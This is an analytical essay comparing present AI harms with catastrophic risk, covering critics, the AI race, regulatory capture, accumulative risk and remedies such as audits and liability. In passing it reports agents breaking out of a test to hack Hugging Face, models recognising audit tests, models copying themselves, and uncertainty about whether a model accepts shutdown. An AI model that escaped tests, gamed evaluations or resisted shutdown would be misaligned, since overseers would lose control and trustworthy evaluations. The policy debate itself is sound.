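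Even if present and catastrophic harms share a cause, work on one can displace work on the other. A legislature that spends its year on loss of control may have no time left for biased hiring software. But critics who raise this objection need evidence that such displacement happens. Müller and Spielkamp cite $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to alignment-focused safety research, but this figure doesn't show that the money would otherwise have gone to victims of discrimination.

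### What the possibility of extinction adds

If stronger accountability would reduce present harms anyway, campaigners could argue for it without mentioning extinction. Noema's contributors write that "we don't need to invoke the specter of human extinction" to justify research on manipulation or on giving AI systems a sense of ethics. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan recommend building institutions that reduce existing risks and could respond to new ones. They ask why anyone should trust society to handle future AI if it won't do the hard work of handling the AI it already has. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* questions the power of private AI companies whether or not extinction is coming.

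This is a good reason to begin with reforms that present harms justify on their own, but it doesn't show that those reforms go far enough. Suppose an inspection system would cost $1 billion a year and prevent $600 million of present harm. Present harms alone wouldn't justify the cost. If the system also lowered the yearly chance of a $2 trillion disaster by 0.02 percentage points, it would save another $400 million a year on average and break even. With any larger reduction, its benefits would exceed its cost. Counting catastrophic risk also affects what inspectors look for, since someone concerned only with discrimination has no reason to test whether a model can copy itself to another server.

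The disaster in the inspection example is survivable, so the calculation requires believing that AI could cause a catastrophe, but not that it could cause extinction. The calculation also leaves out future generations, so it avoids one of Müller and Spielkamp's main objections. They criticise *longtermism*, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions, because even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by countless future lives, can outweigh any present concern.

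Two of their other objections still apply. The 0.02 points would be a personal judgement about an unprecedented event, and nobody could check it by repeated trials, as they could the odds of a coin flip. Müller and Spielkamp also hold that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh violations of basic rights. On that view, the Dutch government owed a remedy to the families it ruined, whatever else the money could have bought. Evidence about causes could not settle this, because the disagreement is about how to weigh harms.

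### Whether fear of catastrophe feeds the race

Some critics think warnings about dangerous AI helped to start the race. In Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, the philosopher Émile Torres said that longtermists promoted artificial general intelligence as humanity's saviour, billionaires believed them and companies formed to build it. Then, Torres said, the same people became alarmed at the speed. In *TESCREAL*, Torres describes the academic version of this argument, published with Gebru in 2024. It traces the race at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, whose initials form the title. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label explains anything.

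*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) opposes the critics but provides some of the best evidence on this point. It shows that Dario Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. That year OpenAI's policy adviser, Page Hedley, proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually coordinate with an international body resembling NATO. Hedley recalled that the company's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

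Alexander tells this history to show that Amodei's warnings are sincere. It also fits part of Torres's account, since Amodei feared a race in 2017 and later co-founded one of the companies leading it. David Krueger, who has worked on AI risk since before Anthropic or OpenAI existed, described the reasoning to Canadian parliamentarians as "If we don't do it, somebody else will", according to openparliament.ca. He added that company leaders also want to make a great deal of money, and that some welcome AI replacing humanity.

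However, people can join the AI race without fearing AI. Alexander notes that Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who isn't worried about extinction, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Customers and investors now sustain the race, so silence about catastrophe wouldn't end it. Torres's history is more useful as a warning against founding yet another company that promises to build the same technology more carefully. In most formal models of AI races, an extra competitor makes disaster more likely. The history gives no comparable reason to oppose audits, or limits that would bind every company.

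### Who gains from talk of a race

Other critics suspect that powerful people talk about races and extinction because doing so serves their interests. Mitchell told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that the pause letter promoted priorities that benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that warnings of extinction present AI companies' work as important enough to demand unprecedented investment.

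Talk of an AI race can also serve opponents of regulation. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) reports that President Trump said, "We have a very big lead, and we're going to keep our lead," when he and the companies signed the White House Accord. Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) reports Gebru's view that AI executives are lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody can hold them "liable through existing laws". She calls the result *regulatory capture*, where an industry shapes the rules meant to control it.

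Alexander replies that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics without a company affiliation, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. The survey is strong evidence that companies did not invent the concern, but weaker evidence about how they use it. Even Krueger, who calls the publicity-stunt theory "demonstrably false", accepts that executives may sometimes exaggerate the danger to promote their products.

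People can also take catastrophic risk seriously without supporting self-regulation. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), an article in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, urges readers to be afraid and calls for aggressive regulation. Gebru's accusation fits the accord, which has no penalties, better than it fits the legislation Amodei wants, which would leave existing liability law in force.

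Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, any more than a manufacturer can guarantee this of a computer. A law that requires safe models would therefore confine the public to restricted services, while a few companies kept full access. A licensing law meant to calm a race would start a new one, because everyone else who wanted to compete would try to get full access by theft, bribery or spending the $100 million or so that Howard thought a model would cost.

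Many people who accept the catastrophic risks share this worry. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) takes AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously but objects that a handful of companies increasingly decide who can work at the frontier. *All Watched Over* (2026) argues that no single party should have a monopoly on intelligence, even to protect everyone else, and that pursuing perfect safety would deprive people of their liberty.

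Howard would regulate how people use AI instead of how they develop it, because "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity". The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face is hard to reconcile with that claim. Howard could answer that running a model in a test already counts as using it. But then rules on use would have to cover laboratory experiments before release, which is much of what supporters of rules on development want. The incident does not undermine his argument about concentrated power, but that argument counts more against licences that keep newcomers out than against inspections that every developer must accept.

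### What measures for present harms may leave unsolved

Safety researchers have the opposite complaint, that fixing present harms would not solve their problem. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) recounts a 2023 interview in which Hinton said his concerns "are different" from Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". A company could compensate every injured customer, publish all its test results and pass every bias audit, yet still not know whether its next model would accept being shut down. A developer with no rivals could face the same problem.

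Some proposals therefore deal only with loss of control. A 2025 open letter called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. According to the Center for AI Safety, its signatories included five Nobel laureates. The ban would not help a teenager whom an existing chatbot encourages to commit suicide, or an applicant rejected by a screening program.

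The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for less than a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that many of the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, credits the letter's success partly to its distinction between preparing to intervene and intervening now. People could sign without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. A coalition that includes people focused on present harms might need a similar compromise, but those people would gain little from tools that nobody uses until AI threatens to escape control.

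Solving the control problem would not prevent every catastrophe either, because an AI that reliably obeys its owner could still help that owner dominate everyone else. *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* asks what it would even mean, in a world ruled by despots, to align machines that can replace all human labour, and concludes that a means of pausing is not enough.

### Catastrophe as an accumulation of smaller harms

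Kasirzadeh connects present harms to catastrophe without relying on a shared cause. Existential risk is usually discussed as a *decisive* catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system causes extinction or irreversible decline through a sudden, large-scale event. Kasirzadeh's *accumulative* hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions could wear down society's ability to recover, until society permanently collapses from a shock it would once have survived.

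On the decisive route, one AI system reaches all critical infrastructure and overrides attempts to correct it. On the accumulative route, many separate systems each damage some part of society, and the effects reinforce one another. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together do serious damage.

A scenario set in 2035 illustrates the process. Convincing fakes make it nearly impossible to tell what is true. Criminals use household devices such as refrigerators to attack power and communication networks. Mass surveillance teaches people to censor themselves, trust in institutions declines, and automated trading makes markets less stable. Finally, an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.

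Earlier, smaller harms make a final shock, such as an attack, more dangerous even if they don't make it more likely. Suppose a healthy society would fail to recover from one such attack in 1,000, and a badly weakened society from one in 100. The earlier harms would then have made each attack ten times as likely to end in collapse.

If Kasirzadeh is right, work on present harms reduces catastrophic risk directly, whatever caused those harms. Surveillance by a government with no rivals would matter as much as a chatbot that a company rushed to market. Müller and Spielkamp propose a similar chain, in which human-rights violations erode democracy, and countries lose the ability to coordinate and so can no longer deal with existential threats. They say this is about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, but that is also the kind of personal judgement about an unprecedented event that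 they criticise in others.

The hypothesis is hard to test. Kasirzadeh says that researchers still need models of how these feedback loops interact, historical data to check the models against, and warning signs of an approaching threshold. Harm can also strengthen institutions, as when the accident at Three Mile Island led American nuclear operators to start inspecting one another.

The accumulative route also would not make all present harms equally urgent. Someone who cared about them only because they might lead to collapse would put the security of power grids far ahead of Robert Williams's wrongful arrest in Detroit, unless such arrests became common enough to destroy trust in the police. Someone who thinks Williams deserved justice for his own sake would rank the two differently.

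### What disclosure, audits, liability and speed limits reach

Four remedies come up repeatedly in these disputes. They address the drivers at different points, so they reach different harms.

| Measure | Harm to customers | Present harm to outsiders | Catastrophic misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Helps customers compare products | Helps victims learn that AI was involved and challenge the result | Can expose weak safeguards, but may also inform attackers | Warns regulators but leaves the fault in place |
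| Audits | Find faults that customers cannot see | Find bias if auditors can see real outcomes | Can test safeguards before release | Limited by the available tests, which a model may recognise |
| Liability | Adds to the pressure from lost sales | Creates pressure where victims can prove their case | Works only up to what the company or its insurer can pay | Deters survivable accidents, but not extinction |
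| Limits on development speed | Little effect on products already in use | Little effect on systems already in use | Give more time to strengthen safeguards | Help most if researchers use the time to find better methods |

Disclosure and liability mainly help people whom AI is already harming, whereas limits on speed mainly address catastrophe. Audits come closest to serving both purposes, because specialists in discrimination and in loss of control can use the same right of access. They would still need different tests, and an auditor who finds a danger needs someone with the authority to stop the release.

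Howard proposes a disclosure requirement that could also address both kinds of harm. Anyone who connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose the connection, and some connections would require safety checks first. Inspectors might catch an unreliable system before it injured anyone, or find a machine for making DNA that could help someone produce a dangerous pathogen. Protecting such machines directly would make misuse harder even if the attacker had an unrestricted model, but it would not prevent biased decisions.

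The measures can also work against one another. If a company must pay for faults it knew about, its lawyers may prefer that nobody looks for them, so stronger liability could make voluntary audits rarer. Compulsory audits would remove the choice not to look. Noema gives the example of limits on open release, which might help contain a dangerous AI but also obstruct efforts to make AI more transparent or prevent monopolies. Such conflicts can arise even when harms share a cause, because a measure has effects beyond the cause it is meant to weaken.

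Krueger would slow the race by restricting access to the huge numbers of chips that leading developers need. Howard thinks such limits are unenforceable because the same kind of chip runs computer games, and thousands of volunteers could train a model together over the internet. He argues that effective enforcement would require surveillance of personal computers. Both could be partly right, since control over large data centres might slow the leading companies without stopping slower projects elsewhere, which would still give researchers some extra time.

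The order of work also depends on how long each task takes. Courts can already hear claims from people injured by chatbots, but governments don't yet have the tools to verify an international slowdown. Even someone who gives present harms more weight might therefore want work on those tools to begin now.

Noema's contributors argued that before an AI could do without people, it would need automated mines, factories and power stations, and that each step towards them would give people warning and a chance to intervene. But the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* fear AI that speeds up its own development, and software can do that without this infrastructure. Working on present harms first is reasonable for someone who expects years of visible warning, but not for someone who expects months, however many causes present and catastrophic harms share.
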